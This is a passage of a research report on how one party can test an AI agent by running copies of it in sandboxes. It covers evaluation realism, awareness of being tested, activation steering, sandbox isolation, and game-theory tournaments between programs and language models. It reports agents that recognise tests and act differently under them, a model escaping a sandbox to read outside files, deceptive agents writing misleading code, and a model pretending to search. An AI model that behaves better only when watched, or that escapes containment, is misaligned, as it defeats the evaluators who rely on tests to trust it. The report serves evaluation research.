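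They take the practical objection more seriously. A capable agent could choose an experiment at random, such as looking up an obscure web page, and the simulator would need a convincing result ready for whichever one the agent chose.

In the donation example, where Cecile's programs handle only numbers, Kovarik and colleagues are confident that no program could tell its real run from a simulated one, as long as her computer has no security flaw that gives the program more information. If the programs handled live bank accounts, she would have to fake balances, old payments and messages from the bank that all agreed with one another.

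Making a sandbox look real gets much harder as the agent interacts more with the world. Suppose each answer from the sandbox is convincing 99% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that makes five queries has about a 5% chance of noticing something wrong, while one that makes 100 has about a 63% chance. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to depend also on how hard the agent tries to find out whether it is in a sandbox.

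A similar contest exists in computer security, where antivirus companies set up decoy machines to attract viruses, and virus writers respond with viruses that try to recognise the decoys. Kovařík and colleagues call this an arms race. They leave open whether more capable AI will be more useful to people building realistic tests or to agents trying to recognise them as tests.

### Simplifying the real deal

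Simplifying the real encounter may be easier than making the sandbox more detailed. Kovařík and colleagues mention limiting the inputs an agent can receive in real use to match those in the tests.

Alice could replace Bobble's access to her bank with a short form. The agent would see the amount to invest, her tolerance for risk and the length of the investment, and would return a list of trades for ordinary software to carry out. This removes web pages, security certificates and confirmation codes as clues to whether the deal is real. If the form allows three amounts, four levels of risk and two lengths, there are only 24 versions, and Alice can test them all, so that none appears only in the real deal. Fourteen runs of each version without a defection, or 336 in total, would rule out a defection rate of 20% or more on any given version with 95% confidence.

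The agent may still find clues outside the form, such as the date on its computer's clock or the time since its last request. It also becomes less useful, because it can't react to news or ask Alice a question. Each field she adds to make up for this multiplies the number of forms to test, and a free-text field makes it impossible to test them all.

### Reusing records of real deals

If the agent needs richer information, the simulator can take it from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI removes users' identifying information from recorded conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has a new model write the next reply.

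Testing a model with regenerated conversations removes most of the clues in a request's wording and format that reveal a test. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each kind of traditional test as tests, often because of obvious signs such as an exam-style question. It classified only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and its rate for regenerated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

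The main remaining clues come from whatever the simulator has to invent after the cut. This matters little for a chat reply, but an agent may make hundreds more tool calls whose results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent these results, and tested how often a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one. The rate was 11.6% at first, and rose to 49.5% after they gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

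This is the best published result for an agent with tools, but it comes from OpenAI's internal coding sessions, where the researchers had the full state of the code. They also improved the simulator over eight rounds against the same kind of judge, which they strengthened along the way. A different or more capable model might still notice a difference between the simulation and the real encounter.

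Old records also carry the style of the model that wrote them, and Li and colleagues found that regenerating the last few messages doesn't remove it. Alice avoids this problem if the records come from the agent she is testing. She should also restore the agent's memory to its state just before the recorded deal, or it may remember how the deal ended. Records can't help if the agent has never done this kind of deal, which might be the reason Alice wants a test.

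### Matching tools, timing, identities and history

Without suitable records, Alice has to build the surroundings herself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clues in the task that reveal a test from clues in the environment, such as odd tools or implausible results. The team started from Petri, an open-source program in which one language model tests another by playing the user and inventing the tool results. To make it more realistic, they intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and copied the agent's instructions and tools.

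On ordinary coding tasks, this removed nearly all the clues that the models of the time could use. When shown a simulated session and a real one, the best model identified the test 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But all of them could still recognise tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, because the task itself was suspicious. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the same tasks also come up in real use, since they would raise the same suspicion there. This should help Alice, because managing $100,000 for a client is ordinary work for Bobble's agent and also gives it a chance to steal.

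Later work measures how often a judge, shown a test transcript and a real one, picks the test as more realistic. This is called the realism win rate. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving Petri real instructions, tool definitions and code. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that better first messages didn't make whole transcripts more convincing. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes a way to plan the files, instructions and tools together before the test starts, so that they are consistent with one another.

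Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two further methods. In the first, a copy of the model under test criticises each planned message or tool result, and the simulator revises it and keeps the most realistic version. The second runs the model inside the actual coding software that its customers use. Here are the realism win rates, with each model judging tests of itself:

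| Model under test | Ordinary Petri test | With criticism and revision | Ordinary coding test | Inside real coding software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods help, but the stronger models still recognise nearly every test, partly because most of the tasks were suspicious. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also started tests from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, but the best single method still gave a win rate below 20% for both Claude models in the table. Their study differs from that of Souly and colleagues in several ways, but it suggests that a sandbox good enough for 2025 models is inadequate for those of 2026.

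Making a test more realistic can also change what it tests. After criticism and revision, the GPT-5.5 tests' score for staying on their intended subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In Alice's case, the most realistic sandbox might be one where the agent never gets a chance to steal. The method also gives the agent some influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model abused this, but if Bobble built the agent to deceive Alice, she should have an unrelated model check the criticism.

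She also can't assume that a more realistic test will make the agent look worse. In the same study, criticism and revision led to more misbehaviour in three of the models and less in GPT-5.5. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often models cheated on their tasks. So she has no standard correction to apply to the results of an unrealistic test.

The other clues depend on the deal:

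- **Timing.** A simulated bank that replies in a few milliseconds is easy to distinguish from a real one. Alice can add delays taken from real records, including the occasional failure.
- **Identities.** An invented client has no address, website or past, so an agent that can search the web will find nothing about it. Alice can use her own name in the sandbox, but then the agent may find no trace of the simulated deal elsewhere.
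- **History.** An agent that normally remembers earlier clients may notice if its memory is empty. Alice needs a snapshot of its current memory. If she tests a week before the deal, the snapshot will be a week out of date.

### Sending tests and real deals through one gateway

Alice could avoid keeping two systems alike by sending every test and every real deal through one gateway, a program that stands between the agent and everything else. The gateway passes the agent's instructions to either the real bank or a simulated one without revealing which. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this arrangement, but it is a natural extension of Cecile's role in the donation example.

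The gateway removes differences in addresses, certificates and tool definitions, and it can hide most timing differences by holding every reply until, say, five seconds after the call. If the real bank takes longer than that in one call out of 1,000, the simulated bank must sometimes be slow too. In the donation game with b = 3, defecting on a slow reply is unprofitable if the simulated bank is slow slightly more than a third as often as the real one.

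The content of the replies can still reveal the test. The gateway can reduce a bank's message to "payment made" unless the agent needs the details for its next step. Bobble could also see real money arrive in its own account and alert the agent through another channel. The gateway therefore works only if the agent has no other source of information, so Bobble can't run the agent on an ordinary server of its own.

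If the gateway can recognise a theft before passing on the instruction, it can block the theft, and Alice hardly needs a test. Kovarik and colleagues likewise note that their donation problem has other solutions. A test is more useful when the harm builds up over many steps, such as a long series of slightly bad trades. But an agent that works over many steps usually needs more contact with the world, which makes it harder to simulate.

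### Reading and steering the copy's suspicion

The copy may suspect that it is in a test without saying so. This is easy to miss when building a sandbox, but a simulator with the opponent's weights can look for it. Anthropic made an earlier version of Petri more realistic by changing whatever led models to write that they were in a test, but it had no concrete evidence of how much this reduced recognition that models didn't express.

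Linear probes for detecting suspicion in a model's activations are still unreliable on individual prompts, but they can give a rough idea of which clues matter. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies one at every layer of several models and finds that larger models depend less on format and more on context. Tidying up the format of a sandbox would therefore do less to fool a large model than a small one.

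The simulator can also use activation steering to try to remove the copy's suspicion that it is being tested. If h is the network's activations at some layer and v is a direction associated with being tested, the simulator replaces h with h + λv during the run. A negative λ should reduce the suspicion, and a larger magnitude has a stronger effect.

In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing rigor and utility*. If Bobble's agent changed by the same amount, trusting it would be worth $15,000 to Alice instead of $25,000. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar result for a later model, which became more willing to cooperate with human misuse.

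The steered copy no longer has the policy that will act in the real encounter. Steering may have removed its suspicion or changed something else. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering an open model with features for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it with features for scheming did. If the directions for suspicion and sycophancy overlap like this, making a copy less suspicious might also make it less eager to please, and it could defect more often for that reason alone.

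*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at a time in three small open models and measures how the others change. Some steering directions don't reliably change even their target behaviour, and steering too strongly produces meaningless text.

Alice can guard against this with a control. She steers one set of copies away from suspicion and another set in random directions by the same amount, and checks that all of them can still carry out a routine deal. If only the first set defects more often than the unsteered copy, she has good reason to distrust that copy's clean record. If neither set does, the unsteered copy may be honest, or the steering may have failed to remove the steered copies' suspicion.

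Bobble could also prepare for this kind of inspection. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a model trained not to set off a detector for deceptive thoughts may learn to deceive without setting it off. They still think interpretability tools may be harder to fool than ordinary tests.

### Keeping the sandbox sealed

Running somebody else's agent is also a security risk. Some file formats for weights can carry programs that run when the file is opened, and an agent's tools are themselves programs. Alice should therefore run the package on a machine with no passwords or private files, and erase the machine afterwards. The copy may also try to escape the sandbox on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

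Isolating the copy makes the test less realistic, because an agent that normally uses the internet will notice if it has no access. A live connection is worse, since the copy could do real damage during the test, as Mythos 5 attempted in UK AISI's exercise. Williams and colleagues run code in a container, a sealed environment on the computer, and use recorded results and read-only access for everything else. Coding agents can run in such a container with their usual software, as in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*. Even read-only access can leak information, because the agent chooses what to look up and could hide a secret in a search term. It is safer to have a separate program fetch approved pages and pass on copies.

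Both sides also have secrets to protect. Kovarik and colleagues expect that cooperation won't require sharing all of an agent's code, just as a person doesn't have to reveal their bank password to show that they plan no betrayal. With a gateway, the agent doesn't need the password, because it writes a placeholder in its instruction and the gateway fills in the password when contacting the bank. The agent sees the same placeholder in tests and real deals, so Bobble can publish one hash that covers both.

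Secrets that affect the agent's decisions, such as the highest price its owner would pay, are harder to protect. A third party could run the copy and reveal only whether it accepted an offer, but the other side could still find the highest price by trying different offers. If there are 100 possible prices, seven yes-or-no answers are enough. The parties should therefore agree in advance on the number of runs and the questions. Recorded deals also contain other clients' secrets. Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying details and published only aggregate results. But a record full of blanks would look like a test, so the simulator should fill them with plausible substitutes.

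### Reporting a test that may not be realistic

Alice would overstate her evidence if she reported that the agent "defects less than 1% of the time" when all 299 runs took place in a sandbox. She should instead write that the copy cooperated in all 299 runs, describe what the copy could see and do, and list the known differences between the sandbox and the actual deal.

She should then report how often the copy mentions a test unprompted and how accurately it identifies tests when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the rate of unprompted mentions as a lower bound on how often a model notices a test. Both measures need a baseline from real use, because models sometimes mistake real work for a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides a baseline for unprompted mentions. Beam, a language model, mentioned being tested about as often in its developer's safety tests as in real use,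 except in tests where users tried to talk it out of its rules.

The realism win rate depends partly on presentation order, because judges tend to find a test more realistic when they see it second, according to *Measuring eval awareness*. The order changed the average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. Alice should show each pair in both orders and report which model judged them. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had models judge ordinary Petri tests of themselves, the win rate was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% for Opus 4.7, so a win rate from a weak judge is poor evidence of how realistic a strong agent would find the test.

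The most useful addition is a checkable forecast. Williams and colleagues commit to a prediction of how often a new model will misbehave before they look at the results from real use, and then compare the two. Most of their forecasts are within a factor of two to five. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system, because with a perfect match their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

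A firm that makes many deals can keep this kind of record for its own sandbox. Alice has only one deal, so she would have to ask how well the same sandbox predicted the agent's behaviour with other clients.

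## How programs and learned agents have fared

Most practical trials of simulation have used hand-written programs or small networks playing simple games. In 2013, members of an online forum held a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 21 entries. Each program received its opponent's source code, which it could read or run, and had ten seconds to choose whether to cooperate or defect. Every pair played one round. If a program ran out of time, it received the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector.

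The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time. Luck strongly affected the results, since three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores, and the original winner dropped to third. The new first-place program defected against everybody except the three unconditional cooperators. The program in second place had defected in every match of the original tournament.

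Programs that ran their opponents had trouble with the four entries that chose at random. A simulator that runs a fifty-fifty opponent once and copies the result will, in a quarter of games, cooperate while the opponent defects. Running the opponent several times and defecting if the results varied would have helped, but few entrants had expected so much randomness. Some simulators also had bugs, including one that crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code of its own.

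The program that came first in the reruns also defended itself against simulators by waiting nine seconds before defecting. A program that tried to simulate it would probably run out of time and score 0 instead of the 1 it would have got for mutual defection. The delay lowered rivals' scores but didn't raise the program's own, which was 1 either way. It may even have lost the program points, because one of the programs that timed out against it cooperated with another constant defector and might otherwise have cooperated with it too. Several entrants had protected their programs with a timer that stopped a slow simulation and defected. Others discussed a more aggressive defence, a program that would overload the simulator by launching endless copies of itself.

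### A tournament where programs could only run each other

The 2014 tournament was closer to sandbox testing, because its eleven bots couldn't read each other's code but could run each other from any history of past moves they chose. Each match lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both bots got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. After every bot had played every other, the lower-scoring half was eliminated, and this repeated until one bot remained or all the remaining bots tied. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times.

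| Bot | How it played | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot | Simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and usually cooperated if it would | Won or shared first place in 968 runs each |
| VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot | Did the same, but never forgave a defection | Shared first place in 963 runs |
| TatForTit | Simulated the next round and sometimes defected near the end | Won 32 runs outright |
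| SimHatingTitForTat | Didn't simulate, and punished any departure from tit for tat | Always survived the first cut but never won |
| TwoFacedTit | Behaved better if the opponent seemed to be a simulator | Survived the first cut in 999 runs but never won |
| Pip | Used many simulations to classify the opponent, in nearly 500 lines of code | Never survived the first cut |

Simulation helped the bots handle the end of the match. When both players know which round is last, the expectation of defection in that round can lead them to defect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The same problem arises with a known limit on nested simulations. A bot that can simulate the last round can detect a planned defection and punish it in advance. If each bot simulates only later rounds, the nested simulations end because they eventually reach the last round.

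One participant worked out a simple bot that cooperates until either player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. In round 98 it also simulates the last two rounds, and defects if the opponent would defect in either. The most an opponent can score against this bot is 300 points, by cooperating throughout.

Punishing in advance can also backfire. At the start of each match, SimpleTFTseerBot simulated the last round and copied what the opponent would do in it. DavidMonRoBot would have defected in that round, so SimpleTFTseerBot defected from the beginning. Each bot lost about 200 points, a much larger loss than the last-round defection would have caused.

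TwoFacedTit is an early, hand-written example of an agent that changes its behaviour when it might be under test. It ran its opponent against a program that simulates whatever it plays. If the opponent was also a simulator, the two would simulate each other endlessly, so a run of more than ten milliseconds suggested that the opponent might be simulating TwoFacedTit too. In that case TwoFacedTit cooperated. Otherwise it played tit for tat and defected in the last round. The trick added only a couple of points per match, and the bot's author suspected that it did well mainly because it resembled tit for tat.

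The tournament is only weak evidence that simulating opponents helps. DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well, and SimHatingTitForTat had the second-highest average score in the first stage without simulating anybody. The elimination rule also rewarded harming rivals. TatForTit usually won its final by defecting in round 99, which gave it the same 300 points as full cooperation but left DavidMonRoBot with 295. Alice has no reason to want Bobble to do worse than she does, so a strategy that wins such a tournament may not suit her.

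### Agents that learn to predict each other

People wrote all of those strategies by hand. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested whether agents could learn something like the ε-grounded FairBot. Two agents played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma over and over, adjusting their policies after each round. A policy consisted of four numbers:

- the probability of predicting the opponent's move before acting, which could be at most 0.999;
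- the probability of cooperating without a prediction;
- the probability of cooperating after predicting cooperation;
- the probability of cooperating after predicting defection.

The opponent may also be predicting, so the predictions are nested. With policies this simple, a formula gives the result of the whole chain, so the agents don't have to run anything.

Agents that simply adjusted their policies towards a higher payoff always learned to defect. The donation game shows why (the condition below is original to this report). Let p be the probability that the opponent makes a prediction, and let r be how much more likely it is to cooperate after predicting cooperation than after predicting defection. An agent gains by cooperating more often only if

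b × p × r > c.

For the ε-grounded FairBot, p is 1 − ε and r is 1, which gives the earlier limit on ε. But two agents that start with random policies will rarely meet the condition. With b = 3 and c = 1, an opponent that predicts half the time would need an r above 2/3. Both agents therefore learn to defect before either learns to reward cooperation.

Hutter solved this with two training methods that take the opponent's learning into account, called LOLA and SOS. Let V₁ and V₂ be the players' payoffs and θ₁ and θ₂ their policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner instead tries to increase

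V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂),

where η∇V₂ is the step that the opponent is about to take to improve its own payoff. The direction of this step depends on θ₁. The learner can therefore discover that if it responds more strongly to cooperation, the opponent will learn to cooperate. SOS is similar but puts limits on how strongly a learner tries to influence its opponent. Both methods led reliably to mutual cooperation.

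The learners did much worse in chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each learner tried to push the other into swerving, and sometimes neither did, which is the worst outcome for both. In another of Hutter's games, two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner could exploit an SOS learner, so owners choosing between the two training methods faced a prisoner's dilemma.

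Hutter's agents still face a very different problem from Alice's. They have only four parameters, so they can't hide much, and they have no sandbox to recognise because a formula replaces the simulation.

### Training an agent against a detective

In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) trained an agent against a second network, the detective, which could run the agent to find out how it would act in any state of the game. The detective was trained to get the highest possible payoff against whatever agent it faced.

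Simulating an opponent's policy has been tested in the Coin Game, where two players move around a small grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains a point for each coin it picks up and loses two when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. Before each move, one player, called the detective, ran 16 simulations of the next four steps. In these, a stand-in for the detective made one of its possible moves and then moved at random, while the other player, a learned agent, responded as it normally would. The average payoffs showed the detective which moves the agent would punish.

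The agent's training accounted for how changes to its policy would change the results of these simulations, and therefore what the detective did. An agent that retaliated against theft gave the detective a reason not to take its coins. The agent was also trained against itself to encourage cooperation between copies.

They compared the result with POLA, an earlier method that anticipates only a few steps of the opponent's learning:

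| Opponent in the Coin Game | Best Response Shaping | POLA | Agent that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every coin it can | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| A copy of the agent | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

POLA agents retaliated more strongly than the new agents against a constant defector but cooperated less with copies of themselves. Another opponent searched through simulated games for the most profitable move. It cooperated fully with the new agents but exploited the POLA agents. It could not be tested against itself because each side would have had to simulate the other forever.

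In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned tit for tat. Without training against itself, it learned to defect in the first round and then copy its opponent, so two such agents never start cooperating. In the Coin Game, agents trained this way extorted their opponents.

The detective does roughly what Alice would do, and the experiment shows that an agent can learn to reward cooperation when it expects to face a simulator. But the networks were small, and the researchers discarded the detective after training, so the trained agents don't test their opponents themselves. A more capable agent might also learn to recognise the simulations, because the opponent in them moves at random.

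### Comparing behaviour without simulating the encounter

Two agents can sometimes cooperate knowing only how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes an experiment that gave two neural networks the same random inputs and measured the average distance between their outputs. Each network received this number, with some noise added, before choosing its move. Neither network had to simulate the other's decision, so the comparison didn't start a chain of simulations.

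The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating was a complicated task for a network. When the researchers trained two networks from scratch, each for its own payoff, all 26 pairs ended up close to mutual defection. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents until its opponent does the same. The researchers therefore first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random networks. After this, 26 of 28 pairs reached an equilibrium with some cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 pairs was −2.77, on a scale where full cooperation is worth −1 and full defection −5. The pairs cooperated almost fully at first, but cooperated less as each network continued training for its own payoff.

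*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves that similarity favours fair outcomes in symmetric games where the effects of the players' actions add up, such as the donation game. The result assumes that the measure of difference treats both players alike, is lowest for copies and reveals little when it is high. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one of them and no worse for the other. Simulation doesn't guarantee this, because recursive simulation also supports extortion.

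Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tried similarity scores on language models. They told each of nine models that its similarity to the other player was some figure between 0% and 100%, then asked it to choose a move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation at a score somewhere between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

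- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less at higher scores and never at 100%.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

A model that cooperates because of such a score treats the score as the chance s that the other player will make the same choice. In the donation game, a player who switches from defection to cooperation gives up c and gains b with probability s, so cooperation is better if s is greater than c/b. This threshold is one third when b = 3 and c = 1, and one half in the game that Kundu and colleagues used. An opponent of the ε-grounded FairBot faces the same calculation, with 1 − ε in place of s.

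FairBot runs its opponent, so the opponent's policy causes FairBot to cooperate, whereas a similarity score shows only that the two players' moves tend to match. Under evidential decision theory, this is a reason to cooperate, because cooperating is evidence that the other player will too, but under causal decision theory it isn't, because neither player's choice affects the other's. GPT-5.4 mini typically reasoned causally and defected even when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more, so stronger models may respond more to these scores.

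The models were far too trusting about where the scores came from. Some cooperated even when told that a score existed but wasn't available. When the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as mostly meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A dishonest opponent could exploit this by inventing a high score.

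The researchers then calculated real scores for five of the models, using four sets of questions. They either applied a fixed formula, usually the share of matching answers, or had each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judge the similarity itself. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved with each kind of score, converted from the published average payoffs:

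| Questions behind the score | Score from a formula | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% |
| Personality | 71% | 63% |
| Problems in decision theory | 43% | 55% |
| Expert-level exam | 2% | 62% |

The formula produced low scores from the exam answers, so the models nearly always defected. But when the models judged for themselves, they found each other similar even though their exam answers differed widely. Exam answers may be a poor predictor of cooperation, so it isn't clear that the low scores were the better guide. For Alice, a sandbox run of the actual deal is more relevant than either the scores or the models' own judgments, if the agent doesn't recognise the sandbox. Bobble could easily build an agent that answers a personality test the way Alice's does and still steals her money.

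### How current models play without any help

Language models used to cooperate fairly often in one-shot dilemmas, but newer ones rarely do. CoopEval, a 2026 comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, found that modern models defect almost every time in the standard one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Kundu and colleagues found the same for every model they tested except GPT-4o, the oldest. A simulator should therefore not assume that a language-model agent will cooperate by default.

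CoopEval also compared four ways of restoring cooperation: binding contracts, mediators that can act for the players, repeated play, and reputation. Contracts worked best and mediation came second. Kundu and colleagues added their similarity scores to this ranking, and the scores' position depended on how they were calculated. Scores from the formula and the moral or personality questions ranked just above mediation. Scores from the models' own judgements ranged from a tie with contracts to fourth place.

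Simulation wasn't among the four mechanisms, so the ranking can't show whether it would do better or worse. But contracts and mediators did well, and Alice may not need to predict what the agent will do if a court or a trusted third party can enforce the deal.

### Reading a strategy instead of running it

If agents act through readable code, a language model can inspect an opponent's strategy before playing against it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests how well this works on 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict from each program's code whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

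The best of the 2025 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness.

To find the correct answers, the researchers ran each program against the cooperator for ten rounds. One such run gives a definite answer for a program without randomness, whereas a reader that is right 88% of the time is wrong about one program in eight. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes, but running a program is still more reliable than reading it for a single, fully specified situation.

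Reading a program's code can also reveal what it would do in situations nobody thought to test. For example, a reader might find a line that makes it defect when the stakes exceed $100,000. A program can't detect that someone is reading it and behave better in response. But its author can still try to mislead the reader, and the code reveals little if a neural network makes the important decisions.

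In the same study, agents based on the Kimi-K2 language model wrote programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, each agent could read the other's latest program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anybody, and some to use deception where it helped.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code designed to mislead a reader, but they gained little from it. One of them wrote a Coin Game program that assumed its opponent was greedy and simulated the opponent's reply to each of the program's possible moves, without using the opponent's code.

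In the first match, the programs often examined the opponent's code while playing. They did this much less in later matches, when the agents already knew how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and more like tit for tat. Similarly, in the 2014 tournament, simple reciprocity did nearly as well as simulation because the players met repeatedly. Alice and Bobble have only one deal, so neither can rely on reciprocity.

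The researchers also estimated which types of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents could be stable, but so could one of deceptive agents.

In a method developed by Lin and colleagues, a language model reads the opponent's code and writes a program that should do well against it. It then runs the two together and revises its program according to the payoffs and any errors. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where players have to cooperate to collect food on a grid. These are mainly tests of coordination, in which the players have little to gain by cheating, so they don't show whether the method can detect an untrustworthy opponent.

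### The smallest experiment that would fill the gap

None of these studies has language-model agents run copies of each other under a grounding rule. Hutter's agents come closest, but they have four parameters and use a formula. Liu and colleagues' negotiators simulate their opponents, but with an imitation instead of a copy.

A first experiment could be small. It needs one open-weight model, the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and the wrapper suggested earlier, in which ordinary code tosses the coin (here with ε = 0.2) and runs the other agent, and the model sees only the simulated move. The prompt would explain all this, so the model would know that it might itself be the copy that the other agent is running. The experiment would compare five conditions:

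1. The agents can't simulate each other.
2. They can, and the prompt looks the same in a sandbox run and in the real encounter.
3. They can, but the prompt reveals which of the two it is.
4. The agent sees a move decided by a coin toss, and the prompt says so.
5. The opponent always defects.

The third condition would measure how much the agents exploit information that they are in a sandbox. The fourth is there because Kundu and colleagues' models responded even to meaningless scores. The researchers should run every condition twice, once telling the model to copy the simulated move, to test whether it can carry out the procedure reliably, and once telling it only to maximise its own payoff, to test whether it would follow the procedure without being told to.

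The most important results would be two numbers from the second condition: the model's cooperation rate after it sees cooperation, m₁, and after it sees defection, m₂. If the answers at different levels are independent, an agent should cooperate with its copy at the rate

(ε + (1 − ε)m₂) / (1 − (1 − ε)(m₁ − m₂)).

With m₁ = 0.9 and m₂ = 0.1, the agents would cooperate in 78% of cases. The opponent gains by cooperating only if m₁ − m₂ is more than c/(b(1 − ε)), or about 0.42. If the model defected whatever it saw, m₁ and m₂ would both be 0, and the agents would cooperate only in the 20% of cases where the code cooperates on their behalf.

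With 200 decisions in each condition, the researchers could measure each cooperation rate to within about seven percentage points. At ε = 0.2, a decision with nested simulation takes four model calls on average, so the whole experiment would need about 4,300 calls.
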